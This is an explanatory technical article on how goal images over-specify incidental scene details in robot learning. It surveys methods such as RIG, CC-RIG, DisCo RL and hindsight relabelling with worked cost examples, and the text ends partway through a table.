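# Over-specified goal images: when robots try to reproduce details that do not matter

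## What a goal image is and which of its details are incidental

A goal image is a picture of a desired final scene that a person gives to a robot as its instruction. The robot's software compares the picture with what its camera records, or feeds both to a trained network, and picks movements that should make the scene look more like the picture. Researchers use goal images because a picture can show things that are awkward to put into words, such as an object's exact final position and angle. The picture also records everything else in front of the camera.

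Suppose a user wants a robot arm to move a mug from the left side of a table to a tray on the right. The user has a photograph from yesterday, when the mug was on the tray. In the photograph, a book lies at the back of the table, and a lamp on a shelf behind the table is on. Today the book is near the front, where the user left it, and the lamp is off. The arm can reach the book but not the lamp. The user gives the robot the photograph only to show where the mug should go, but it also specifies a position for the book, a state for the lamp and the pose in which the arm happened to stop.

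An incidental detail is anything visible in a goal image that the user did not mean to request. Here, the book, the lamp and the arm's pose are incidental. The photograph is also a stale goal image, because irrelevant parts of the scene have changed since the user took it. *RT-Trajectory* (Gu, Kirmani et al., 2023), a study of ways to instruct robots, describes goal images as "over-specified on the end state" because they define an entire configuration, parts of which may be irrelevant, such as background pixels. Language has the opposite weakness, since a command such as "pick can" leaves open many different final scenes.

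*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a Google DeepMind model that controls several kinds of robot arm, defines a task by its valid start and end states. For "insert the apple into the bowl", the valid end states are all those with the apple inside the bowl. The goal image is an example of the task being solved, not a particular state that the robot should reach. The acceptable set is the set of all satisfactory final scenes. For the mug task, it contains every scene with the mug on the tray, wherever the book lies and whether or not the lamp is on. The photograph shows one of these scenes but does not show which others are acceptable.

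Goal images don't have to be old photographs. A user could take a new picture, but He and Myers (2023), in *Goal representations for instruction following*, point out that the user would probably have to perform the task first, which defeats much of the purpose. A newer method uses an image editor to alter the robot's current camera view according to a written instruction. That should keep the book and the lamp as they are now, but *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) reports that general-purpose editors also change the background, and that these unintended changes mislead the policies that receive the pictures.

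### Three ways a goal image drives behaviour

A robot can use a goal image as an input to a policy that imitates people, as the basis of a reward, or as the target of a planner. Incidental details affect each of these uses differently.

A goal-conditioned policy is a learned controller that takes a goal and the current observation as input and outputs actions. Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, trained such policies on recordings of people steering a simulated arm around a desk out of curiosity. In the simpler of their two methods, the software encodes the current camera image and the arm's joint readings as a vector, encodes the goal in the same way, and feeds both vectors to a network that outputs a probability distribution over the next action. The arm carries out an action drawn from that distribution, and the cycle repeats 30 times a second.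 Training adjusts the network to make the actions people actually took as probable as possible. The software never computes a difference between the present scene and the goal image, so whether the book in the photograph affects the arm depends on what the network has learned from its training data and can't be determined from the formula.

With a reward, the comparison is explicit. In reinforcement learning a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward, so somebody has to define the reward. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, derive it from the goal image. They first train an encoder that compresses each camera image into a short vector. At each step the policy receives the vector of the current image and the vector $z_g$ of the goal image and outputs an action, to which the software adds some random noise so that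 the robot explores. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, the encoder turns it into a vector $z'$, and the reward is

$$r = -\|z' - z_g\|,$$

the negative distance between the two encodings. They avoid comparing raw pixels because similar arrangements of objects can look extremely different as images. The lamp is a good illustration: switching it on changes nearly every pixel and moves nothing on the table. An encoder softens this problem without removing it. Theirs learns by reconstructing whole images, and no part of that training tells it that the mug matters more than the book. Rewards of this form remain in use. *GORDON* (2026), a method for long manipulation tasks, rewards closeness to the average encoding of the final frames of several demonstrations, with each frame represented as a graph of objects. It adds a separate classifier for success, since several states can lie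 close to the goal encoding and still fail the task.

Planners use the goal image without training a policy or a reward for it. They rely on a latent world model, a network that encodes images as vectors and predicts how actions change those vectors. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) sets out one control step for a real arm:

1. The encoder turns the current camera frame and the goal image into two sets of feature vectors.
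2. The planner samples many candidate action sequences at random, and the world model predicts the encoding that each would lead to.
3. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between its predicted encoding and the goal encoding, keeps the best ones, samples new candidates around them and repeats this several times.
4. The arm executes only the first action of the winning sequence. The camera takes a new frame, and planning starts afresh.

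Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, call this a common way to turn a pretrained world model into a controller, since it needs nothing beyond a goal image. The score itself shows what that convenience costs. In the version of Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, the encoder divides each image into $N = 256$ patches and describes each patch with $D = 1280$ numbers. Write $u_p$ for the numbers that describe patch $p$ of a predicted scene, and $g_p$ for those of the same patch in the goal image. The cost of the predicted scene is then

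$$\text{cost} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p=1}^{N} \frac{\|u_p - g_p\|^2}{D},$$

a plain average of the squared differences over all patches and all numbers. A patch that shows the book has the same weight in this sum as a patch that shows the mug, and so does a patch of bare wall. Mylonas and Spyropoulos study a ball in simple mazes, where clutter is not the difficulty; their concern is that a scene can look close to the goal while a wall stands in between. But the same formula applied to the table would charge the robot for every visible difference from the photograph.

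### Why whole frames are cheap

Developers often use the whole picture as the goal instead of marking the part that counts, largely because training data is expensive. Hindsight relabelling gets more out of that data by training on a recorded trajectory as if the scene it ended in had been its goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gave the technique its name. When an arm tries to push a box to a target and misses, the recording doesn't show how to reach the target, but it does show how to get the box to where it ended up. The method therefore stores the attempt a second time with that place as the goal. In a toy problem where a program must flip a row of bits into a target pattern and gets no hint until all of them match, a standard learning algorithm could handle at most 13 bits without relabelling and 50 with it.

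In the robot tasks of that paper, the goal was the position of one object, given as three numbers with a tolerance, rather than an image. A simple function extracted those numbers from the full state of the simulator, so somebody had already decided to leave the arm's joint angles and the box's rotation out of the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues also allow for goals that specify the complete state, in which case the function returns the state unchanged. Relabelling with images is like this second case, because the entire final frame becomes the goal and no designer has separated the box from its surroundings.

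Relabelling produces goal images with almost no human effort. Lynch and colleagues cut random windows out of their recordings and use the last frame of each window as its goal, which yields a huge number of examples without human labels. Myers and He had 47,000 robot trajectories without descriptions and 7,000 with them, and relabelling let them train on both sets. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020), people write instructions for only a small share of the recorded windows, while every window supplies a goal image. Having people outline the relevant object in each final frame would bring back the labour that the method avoids.

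As Lynch and colleagues note, a relabelled goal is guaranteed to be reachable, because the robot has just reached it. A less obvious problem is that every incidental detail in the goal also matches how the recording ended. If the goal frame shows the book in a new place, something moved it during the recording, often the arm. A policy trained only on such pairs has no examples of goal images in which the book is elsewhere for reasons unrelated to the task. Yesterday's photograph is such an image, and the closest training example is a recording in which the arm moved the book.

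Bousmalis and colleagues partly broke this link. For successful attempts, they also used as the goal image the last image of a different attempt that had succeeded at the same task, so the goal image and the actual outcome could match on the task and differ elsewhere. To find such pairs, they needed to know which attempts had succeeded. People marked the moment of success in recorded episodes, and a classifier learned from those marks. The method therefore needed human labels again, though these took less work than outlining every object.

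In the same paper, Bousmalis and colleagues, who developed a large robot model, acknowledged the problem early. They write that learning from visual goals is challenging because images hold a lot of information that may be unrelated to the desired behaviour, "such as lighting or positions of distractors". A distractor is an object or visual change in the scene that has no bearing on the task. They make the point in passing in a review of related research, crediting earlier work by Pinto and colleagues, and do not measure how much such details hurt performance. Their robots would have provided only a mild test anyway, because they all worked in a controlled laboratory against similar backgrounds.

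### What the robot can do about each detail

Incidental details do different kinds of harm, and the harm depends largely on whether the robot can reproduce the detail.

**The robot's own pose.** The arm can usually return to the pose in the photograph, so matching it probably just wastes effort. After setting the mug on the tray, the robot may spend more time arranging its elbow and gripper. Sometimes, though, the pose matters. In the reaching tests of *V-JEPA 2*, the robot only had to bring its gripper to the place shown in the goal image, and it came within 4 cm. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) gave a simulated arm 24 goals, each defined as an image. Six were arm postures, two involved reaching a cube, and sixteen involved pushing or picking and placing one. The test for a posture goal checked the joint positions, while the test for a pushing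 goal checked only whether the cube was within 15 cm of its target. An image of an arm beside a cube could represent either kind of goal, and the image alone doesn't show which test applies.

**Movable objects.** The robot can also reproduce the position of the book by moving it. This would be a collateral change, meaning a change to the scene that the user did not request, and a planner that scores the whole image would count it as progress. Goal images easily pick up such details. Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026) made the goal images for *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* by having a person perform each pushing task first and photographing the result. They observe that the person can easily nudge neighbouring objects in a crowded scene, and they suspect that these accidental shifts draw the policy away from the main task. Their success rates only partly fit that suspicion. When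 the task was to push two objects together, the goal-image policy fell from 60% with only those two objects on the table to 40% with three or five, while a policy given two clicked points and a task label stayed at 70%. When the task was to push one object to a given spot, going from one object to five lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points for the goal-image policy and 35 for the clicked-point policy, so clutter made that task harder with either kind of instruction. Each crowded setting had ten trials, and nobody tested the same scenes without the accidental shifts.

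Some incidental details are outside the robot's control, such as lighting, wall texture, camera position and the lamp on its shelf. They can make the goal image impossible to reproduce through any sequence of the robot's actions, and software that waits for a close match before it stops may then never stop. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) splits the state of the world into a part that actions influence and a part that changes independently of them, trains an encoder to keep the two apart, and has the planner compare only the controllable part with the goal image. On a simulated block-pushing task with two coloured rectangles intruding on the image, this planner succeeded in 87% of trials, compared with 1% for the model it was built from. Without the rectangles, the older model did better, at 96% against 78%. It failed with them because its encoding had lost most of its information during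 training, so the comparison tests how well a model learns to encode a cluttered image at least as much as it tests the choice of goal.

If details were sorted only by whether the robot can control them, the objective would exclude the lamp but still include the book, because the robot can move the book. We also need to ask whether a detail matters to the task. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes an earlier method, Denoised MDPs, which divided information into four types and counted as useful only what is both controllable and related to the reward. That rule works better for choosing what belongs in a goal than for choosing what the robot should attend to in the present. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) describes features that a robot can neither control nor predict but on which its best action depends.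 A person's hand reaching across the table would be one example. The robot should not try to reproduce the hand's position from a photograph, but it should take the hand into account while it carries the mug.

How the details are sorted also depends on the robot and the user. If the arm can reach the lamp's switch, the goal is no longer unreachable, and the robot may switch on the lamp to match the image. A user who plans to read might want the lamp on as well as the mug on the tray, and could send the same photograph.

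## Why one image asks for too much: the formal argument

We can see what a goal image adds to a request by first writing the request without one. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) does this for a broad class of tasks in which a robot has to bring a table, a room or a house into a specified state. The scene's state $s$ lists the position and orientation of every rigid object or part. The robot starts in state $s_0$ and succeeds if it reaches any state in the acceptable set $S^*$. A convenient way to define $S^*$ is as the set of states that pass every test in a list of yes-or-no tests. The mug task needs only one test, which is whether the mug stands on the tray.

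The robot does not receive $S^*$ itself. A goal-specification function $\phi$ turns the starting state and the acceptable set into something the robot can use:

$$g = \phi(s_0, S^*).$$

The robot then has to reach some member of $S^*$ using only $g$ and its own sensors. Batra and colleagues list several forms $g$ can take, including a sentence, a set of target coordinates and a picture.

A goal image shows one scene, $s^*$, from the set of acceptable scenes. Software that minimizes the distance between the current scene and the image therefore works towards $s^*$ alone. The distance is zero at $s^*$ and positive for any scene that looks different, including scenes that would satisfy the user just as well. This would be harmless if every acceptable scene were still closer to the image than every unacceptable one, but a goal image doesn't guarantee that order, as a small example shows.

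Pictures can also specify too little. Batra and colleagues point out that an object outside the view could be in many places, and that a picture may be a poor way to ask for one object to be put inside another. A single photograph can have both faults if it specifies the book's position on the table but doesn't show what should be in the drawer.

### Three parts of a scene

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its four types of information with a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain is controllable and relevant. Opening it scares away a bird, so the bird is controllable but irrelevant. The weather is relevant because it affects the sunlight, but the person can't control it. A plane in the distance is neither controllable nor relevant.

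In the mug task, the mug corresponds to the curtain, the book to the bird and the lamp to the plane. We can write the state as $s = (r, c, u)$, where $r$ is the relevant part, $c$ is the controllable but irrelevant part, and $u$ is the uncontrollable part. The arm's final pose belongs in $c$ with the book. The user's acceptable set restricts only $r$, but a distance to the photograph depends on all three.

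This is a problem for any method that filters a scene by discarding only the details that do not affect the reward. If the reward is closeness to the photograph, the book's position affects it, so the filter keeps the book. Deciding which details matter has to start from what the user wants, which this reward does not describe correctly.

### The table scene in numbers

Suppose a planner scores each scene with

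$$\text{cost} = e_{\text{mug}}^2 + 4\,e_{\text{book}}^2 + 500,$$

where the two errors are the distances in centimetres of the mug and the book from their places in yesterday's photograph. The 500 is a lighting term for the lamp, which the arm cannot reach. The book has a weight of 4 because it fills more of the picture than the mug. These numbers are illustrative, and a real encoder would not separate the objects so neatly. At the start the mug is 30 cm from its place in the photograph and the book is 20 cm from its own.

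| What the robot moves | Mug term | Book term | Lighting term | Total cost | Mug on the tray? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 1600 | 500 | 3000 | No |
| Only the mug | 0 | 1600 | 500 | 2100 | Yes |
| Only the book | 900 | 0 | 500 | 1400 | No |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | Yes |

A planner with time for only one move will move the book and not the mug. With time for two, it will move both, which puts the mug on the tray but also moves the book unnecessarily.

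The weights determine which object the planner moves first. Moving the mug lowers the cost by 900, and moving the book lowers it by 400 times the book's weight, so the book comes first only if its weight is above 2.25. With equal weights, the planner would start with the mug. The collateral change is harder to avoid, because as long as the book has any weight, a planner with time to spare can lower the cost by moving it, unless the cost also includes a penalty for movement.

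The lighting term adds 500 to every row, so it doesn't affect which move the planner chooses. Wang and colleagues make the general point that an agent choosing its actions can ignore an uncontrollable factor if it only adds to the reward and doesn't affect anything the agent controls. An agent sailing a boat can't ignore the wind, which changes what the boat does.

The lamp does matter when the software has to decide whether it has finished. If the robot stops only when the cost falls below 400, it will never stop, even after reproducing everything within its reach. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because any threshold high enough to accept what the user asked for, the scene with only the mug moved (2100), will also accept the failure in which only the book is moved (1400).

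Byrd and colleagues remove the uncontrollable part from the comparison, which solves only the stopping problem. Here, that would subtract 500 from every row, leaving totals of 2500, 1600, 900 and 0. The robot could then tell when it had reproduced the scene, but it would still move the book first.

### When the image comes from the current scene

The result changes if an image editor makes the goal image from the robot's current camera view and moves only the mug. The terms for the book and the lamp then start at 0, and the total cost starts at 900. Moving the mug brings it down to 0. If the arm nudges the book by 5 cm on the way, the cost is $4 \times 5^2 = 100$, so a planner choosing between the two routes will take the one that does not move the book.

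The same detail that made the robot move the book now discourages it from disturbing the book. A goal mask that excluded the book from the comparison would remove this protection, because both routes would then end at a cost of 0. But if every route to the tray disturbs the book by 5 cm, the planner will still deliver the mug, since a cost of 100 is much lower than 900. Batra and colleagues want benchmarks to apply a stricter rule and give a score of zero to any robot that disturbs unrelated objects.

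An incidental detail therefore does harm mainly when the image is stale. The notation of Batra and colleagues can represent this difference because $\phi$ takes the starting state $s_0$ as an input, which is used in editing a view of the current table but not in reusing yesterday's photograph. A robot that knows its goal image is fresh can treat any difference between the image and its camera view as the request. With a stale image, the difference also includes the book and the lamp.

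Even if we know the user wants the mug on the tray, the book's position, the lamp's state and the arm's pose may each be part of the request or not, which gives $2^3 = 8$ possible requests. A different set of scenes satisfies each request, but the photographed scene satisfies all eight, so no encoder can determine from the image alone which one the user meant. That information has to come from somewhere else, such as a designer's judgement, more examples or experience with other tasks.

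### Choosing by hand what counts

A designer can supply the information by writing a function $m(s)$ that keeps some coordinates of the state and drops the rest. The robot then compares $m(s)$ with $m(s^*)$. If $m$ keeps only the mug's position, the cost in the example is 900 at the start and 0 once the mug is on the tray, wherever the book is. *Hindsight Experience Replay* used such a function to define a goal as the position of one object.

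*DisCo RL* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2021) argues that choosing the coordinates takes effort and insight, and becomes very difficult when the state is an image. In a simulator, the same coordinate can always refer to the mug, but a pixel in an image shows the mug only while the mug is at that spot. Some researchers train encoders that represent each object separately, and others have tried masking parts of the goal image on real robots.

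Planners that compare complete encodings still need values for any coordinates dropped from the goal. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) tests one way to supply them, using world models that observe the scene as a cloud of points in space. A small network receives a target pose and predicts the encoding of a complete goal scene. When the network also received the encoding of the current scene, at least one version of it matched planning with a full goal observation in every setting.

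The current scene mattered only when the target left something unspecified. In a task with a cube, the target did not specify the arm's configuration, and leaving out the current scene lowered success by up to 10 percentage points. In the other tasks, the target specified everything that moved, and the network did equally well without the current scene. A plausible explanation is that the network used the current scene to fill in the arm, so the goal matched the current scene in everything except the target.

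A planner can also compare encodings along only a few directions. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) reports that on most tasks a few directions gave the same planning success as the full distance, and concludes that the encoding holds a lot of information irrelevant to planning. Random directions gave similar results, although the planner needed more of them. A random direction generally mixes the mug with the book, so this result suggests that the encoding is redundant but does little to show whether the planner now ignores the book.

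### Goal distributions

A mask either keeps a coordinate or drops it. Nasiriany and colleagues instead use a probability distribution over states as the goal, so some coordinates can matter more than others. The robot's reward for a state is the logarithm of that state's probability under the distribution. A single goal state is the special case where all the probability is at one point, and a mask is the case where the distribution is uniform over the ignored coordinates.

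In principle, this form can represent any reward that depends on the state. For a reward $r(s)$, the logarithm of a distribution proportional to $e^{r(s)}$ equals $r(s)$ plus a constant, and the constant does not change which behaviour is best. In practice, a designer has to choose a manageable family of distributions, and that choice limits which goals the robot can receive.

The simplest family that Nasiriany and colleagues use is the Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Leaving out constants, the reward is

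$$r(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(s-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

The user provides several example end states, and the software fits $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to them. The mean $\mu$ is the average end state, and the covariance $\Sigma$ measures how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. If the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each error by that coordinate's standard deviation before squaring it.

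If a coordinate is 5 cm from its mean, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(5/1)^2 = 12.5$ when its spread across the examples is 1 cm, and $\tfrac{1}{2}(5/20)^2$, or about 0.03, when its spread is 20 cm.

Now suppose the user supplies examples in which the mug is always within about 1 cm of the same spot on the tray, while the book's position has a spread of 20 cm. If the mug is 30 cm from its mean position and the book is 20 cm from its own, the mug's penalty is 450 and the book's is 0.5, so a planner with one move will move the mug.

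Even when the penalty is only 0.5, a planner with spare time can increase its reward by moving the book. Nasiriany and colleagues remove small weights by setting every entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$ with an absolute value below 0.25 to zero. *Goal-Directed Exploration and Skill Reuse* (Pong, 2021), a doctoral thesis that covers the same method, explains that the software first scales the matrix so that its largest entry is 1. If the coordinates vary independently, this removes roughly any coordinate whose spread is more than twice the smallest one. It correctly removes the book from the reward, but it would also remove a coordinate that the user cares about and is willing to see vary, such as the mug's position along a very long tray.

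### Why "next to the box" needs more than one state

Suppose the user wants the mug just to the right of a box, wherever the box is along the table. A single goal state gives each object a fixed position. If both are 20 cm further along the table, the software records two 20 cm errors, even though the mug is where the user wants it relative to the box. Masking positions does not solve this, because ignoring the box's position still ties the mug to a fixed spot on the table, and ignoring both positions leaves no goal.

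Several examples with the box in different places do contain the relation, because the two positions change together. Let $x$ be the mug's distance from its average position and $y$ the box's distance from its own, both measured along the table. If the box's position has a spread of 20 cm and the gap between the two objects has a spread of 1 cm, the fitted reward is

$$r = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x-y)^2 + (y/20)^2\right].$$

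Moving both objects by 20 cm gives a penalty of only 0.5, while moving the mug 5 cm with the box at its average position gives 12.5. Squared distance from a single goal state would reverse this ranking, giving 800 for the harmless shift and 25 for the real mistake.

Nasiriany and colleagues also use a mixture of four Gaussians for tasks with several separate solutions. For camera images, they fit a Gaussian to an encoder's output vectors. The policy takes the distribution's parameters as input, so a single policy can serve many tasks.

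Hindsight relabelling still works in this scheme. The software replaces the mean with a state the robot reached and picks a covariance from those already in use. Unlike an ordinary final frame, the relabelled goal therefore specifies which coordinates matter.

### What the DisCo RL experiments found

Nasiriany and colleagues tested goal distributions in three simulated environments, with 30 to 50 examples per task and five training runs for each result. In the task most like the mug problem, a robot arm had to put a red block into a tray. The positions of the tray and the three other blocks didn't matter. Pong explains that the tray was heavy and slow to move, so a robot that dragged it to a particular place would have had no time left for the red block and would have failed the task.

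In a second task, the robot had to move an object to any one of four places in a two-dimensional world. In a third, which used camera images of 48 by 48 pixels, the robot had to move its hand to a fixed position despite visual distractions.

The researchers compared their method, goal distributions, with training on the true reward and with VICE, an earlier method that trains a classifier on examples of success and uses its output as the reward. Goal distributions consistently did better than VICE and often matched training on the true reward. VICE may have had too little data here, since its developers had used hundreds to thousands of examples.

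These results show that a robot can learn from a fitted distribution to ignore details that vary across the examples. They provide less evidence that it can do this from images, because in both tasks with objects the robot received coordinates from the simulator, and in the image task it only had to move its own hand.

On longer tasks, the distribution-based method completed significantly more subtasks than a policy that used hindsight relabelling and received one complete final state as its goal. In one task the arm had to move four blocks into a box, and similar tasks involved four objects in the flat world and three shelves that attach to a pole. But the distribution-based method also received 30 to 50 pairs of example states for each subtask and worked through the subtasks in order, while the other policy pursued the final state from the beginning. Because of these differences, the comparison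 can't show how much of the gap came from the form of the goal.

Pong found that the single-state policy in the arm environment quickly learned to bring the gripper to its position in the goal state but did poorly at moving blocks. Pong concludes that the policy optimised the parts of the goal that were easiest to match and neglected the important ones.

Each test goal in this comparison was fresh, meaning it was a copy of the starting state with only the red block's position changed to one inside the tray. This removed any reason to move the other blocks, but it also required the gripper to finish where it had started. A policy that gave most weight to the gripper's position could do well on that part of the goal by not moving. A fresh goal can therefore still specify too much about the robot itself.

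### Learning from other tasks what matters

Thirty examples take much more effort to provide than one photograph. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) needed only five because they also used experience from other tasks. They first trained a classifier on many tasks with labelled successes and failures, so that it could adapt to a new task from a few successful scenes. The adapted classifier's output then served as the reward or planning objective.

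The training data for arranging two objects covered 122 tasks and 5,490 different images. The researchers put the arm in a random position in every image, because its position didn't affect success, and added distractors to about a third of the images. The classifier could learn from these tasks that the arm's pose doesn't matter, even if the user's five examples all happened to show the same pose.

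In a simulated navigation task, the agent had to approach one object in a room with several distractors. It succeeded in 77.8% of 45 trials with the classifier, compared with 33% when the reward was based on pixel distance and 44% when it was based on distance between encodings. Both distance methods had the same five examples and measured the distance to the closest one. Additional images were therefore not enough without a way to learn what they had in common.

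Pixel distance worked better when the robot had to arrange a simulated rope into a given shape. The median error was 0.54 for pixel distance, 0.59 for encoding distance and 0.27 for the classifier. Xie and colleagues attribute pixel distance's reasonable result to clean images with a fixed background, where few incidental details could differ from the goal. On a real arm, the classifier failed most often because of distractor objects it had not seen before, so training on other tasks had taught it to ignore only some irrelevant details.

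### Where the argument can fail

Several examples help only if the irrelevant details differ between them. The user might take 30 photographs in one evening, moving the mug slightly each time but leaving the lamp on and the book at the back of the table. The book's position barely varies, so the fitted distribution gives it a very high weight, and the robot will move the book just as it would with one photograph. The lamp gets a high weight too. The cut-off in DisCo RL compares each entry with the largest one, so a lamp that never changes could even push the mug's entry below 0.25 and out of the reward.

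The examples for the red block task avoided this problem because the researchers had put the tray, the other blocks and the gripper in random positions. Someone at home would have to know that such variation is useful and make the effort to create it.

Batra and colleagues suggest letting a robot also experience scenes that are not goals, so that it can learn which attributes matter. A scene with the lamp on and the mug off the tray would show that having the lamp on is not enough for success. But the robot would need a successful scene with the lamp off to learn that the lamp doesn't have to be on.

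With few examples, the software can also find relations that are not there. Ten coordinates form 45 pairs, and in 30 examples some pairs may by chance seem to move together. Pong gives such spurious dependencies as the reason for the cut-off.

The calculation with the mug and the book also assumes that the robot's software minimises the cost. Planners try to, but *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* notes that their encodings may lack information the task requires and that their predictions may drift from what would actually happen. If a planner's encoding barely represents the book, moving the book would hardly lower the cost it computes, so it may not move the book.

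The calculation applies less directly to policies that learn by imitation, because they do not compute a cost when they choose an action. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) proved in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that imitation learning with hindsight relabelling does not necessarily improve the policy, although a simple change guarantees improvement under certain assumptions. The lowest total in the table is therefore a poor predictor of what an imitation policy will do when given yesterday's photograph as its goal.

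## Training experiments with agents that practise on image goals

Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups trained robots without writing a reward for each task. The software generated goal scenes, and the robot practised reaching them until it could reproduce the scene in a goal image that a user supplied. The earliest of these methods encoded whole images. Later ones left out parts of the goal, such as the background or the robot's arm, and comparing the two kinds shows how much irrelevant detail slows learning. Researchers made most of these comparisons in simulators, where they can recolour an object or add a second one without changing anything else.

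### RIG: practising on imagined scenes

The method that the others built on was RIG, short for reinforcement learning with imagined goals, by Nair and colleagues, which rewards closeness between the encodings of the current image and the goal image. The encoder is half of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together. For an image $s$, the encoder outputs a small cloud of possible vectors, $q(z \mid s)$, and a decoder tries to redraw the image from a vector in that cloud. Training minimises

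$$\text{redrawing error} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $p(z)$ is a standard bell-shaped distribution, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the cloud is from it, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. The second term packs the encodings of all images into one region, so a vector drawn at random from the region usually corresponds to a plausible scene.

RIG uses these random vectors as practice goals:

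1. The arm moves at random while the camera records images, 10,000 of them for most tasks, and the autoencoder learns from the recordings.
2. The software fits a bell-shaped distribution to the encodings and draws a vector from it. This is the imagined goal.
3. The policy tries to reach the imagined goal and collects reward for closeness.
4. When the policy later learns from its stored attempts, the software swaps in other goals. Half are new imagined goals, and half are scenes that the arm reached later in the same attempt, as in hindsight relabelling.

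In simulated reaching and pushing, RIG performed nearly as well as a policy that received the true positions of the objects. On a real arm, it learned to push a puck after about 25,000 steps of practice. Over 15 trials, the puck ended an average of 4.5 cm from its goal, compared with 14.9 cm for a version of *Hindsight Experience Replay* that compared raw pixels.

The encoder's clouds are narrower in some directions than in others. Nair and colleagues tried weighting the reward by this narrowness, so that errors counted more where the encoder was more certain, but the plain distance worked much better. They suspect that very narrow directions produced enormous rewards and made learning harder. The weights would also have been a poor guide to what the user wants, because an encoder can be certain about the position of a book that doesn't matter to the user.

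These tests of RIG involved few incidental details. To make a goal image, the researchers moved the arm and objects in the same scene and took a picture, so the background always matched.

### CC-RIG: goals from the wrong scene

RIG assumes that the robot can reach any scene in its training images at any time. This assumption fails when the scenes differ from one attempt to the next. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot with a blue puck in front of it. If the robot has also practised with red pucks, RIG may generate a goal image that shows a red puck at the far end of the table, a scene the robot can't produce by pushing the blue one.

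CC-RIG keeps RIG's practice loop but changes the encoder. At the start of each attempt, the software saves the first camera image and encodes it as a context vector $z_c$. A second vector $z$ encodes the current image, and the decoder receives both. Training penalises information that passes through $z$ but not through $z_c$. The penalty is therefore lowest when $z_c$ holds everything that stays the same during an attempt, such as the puck's colour and the background, and $z$ holds only what changes.

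To imagine a goal, the software draws a new $z$ and keeps the $z_c$ of the present scene. The result is the blue puck in a new place. The reward changes too, because the full encodings of the current scene and the goal share the same context:

$$\|(z', z_c) - (z_g, z_c)\| = \|z' - z_g\|.$$

The colour of the puck drops out of the comparison, and so does anything else that the context holds.

In a simulator that gave the puck a random colour in each attempt, RIG never improved on the random policy it started with, while CC-RIG approached the performance of a policy that knew the true positions. The results were similar in a task where a dot of random colour had to get around walls in 15 different layouts, although CC-RIG needed more practice there.

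The gain on a real arm was smaller. The robot trained on about three hours of random pushing with 20 objects, one at a time in a bin, followed by a little extra practice. The median distance between the object and its goal was 17.1 cm for RIG and 14.0 cm for CC-RIG. With objects not in the training data, the median for CC-RIG was 11.5 cm. Each median comes from ten trials. On the familiar objects, the standard deviation was 8.2 cm for RIG and 6.9 cm for CC-RIG, so the 3 cm gap is weak evidence. A second measure compared the position of the object's centre in the final image and in the goal image. Over 40 trials per method, the distance was 94 pixels for RIG and 57 for CC-RIG.

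In the mug task, CC-RIG's encoder would put the lamp in the context, because the lamp doesn't change while the arm works. The arm can move the book during an attempt, so the book's position would go in $z$ with the mug's, and the reward would still cover it. A stale photograph adds another difficulty, because the encoder learned from pairs of images taken during the same attempt, under the same light. Here the lamp would be on in the photograph and off in the first image. The experiments did not include such pairs, so they don't show how well the encoder would handle them.

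### Asking people which differences matter

CC-RIG detects what changes within an attempt, which is only a rough guide to what a user wants. In *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues instead asked people to compare pairs of images. Each question covers one factor, meaning one way in which scenes can differ, such as which image shows the door open wider or has brighter lighting. The answers only rank the two images on that factor, without measuring it.

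From these comparisons, an encoder learns to give each labelled factor its own coordinate. The user then names the factors that matter, and the software keeps only those coordinates, written $e_I(s)$ for an image $s$. It draws practice goals evenly from the range of values that the coordinates take in the labelled images, and the reward is

$$r = -\|e_I(s') - z_g\|^2.$$

This reward is RIG's with the unwanted coordinates removed. It resembles the hand-written goal function in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, except that the encoder has to extract the coordinates from an image.

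The method needs fairly little labelling. The training sets had only 256 or 512 images, and about 1,024 labelled pairs were generally enough for good performance. That is about 3% of the possible pairs for 256 images and less than 1% for 512. The method also worked well without labels for irrelevant factors such as lighting and the position of the robot's hand.

Lee and colleagues made RIG's simulated tasks harder by adding blocks and randomly changing the lighting or colours. The arm had to push or pick up a particular object, or open a door to a given angle. Their method learned faster than both RIG and Skew-Fit, a successor to RIG that practises more on rarely seen scenes, and its lead was largest in the more varied scenes. A version of Skew-Fit that also learned to predict the exact values of the factors did worse, even though exact values contain more information than comparisons. The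 information was apparently more useful when the encoding separated it from the rest than when it was merely present.

The appendix to *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) shows what an ordinary autoencoder had learned about a table with three blocks. For each factor, the researchers looked for the coordinate of the encoding that correlated with it most strongly. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

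| Factor | Ordinary autoencoder | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's hand, left to right | 0.95 | 0.98 |
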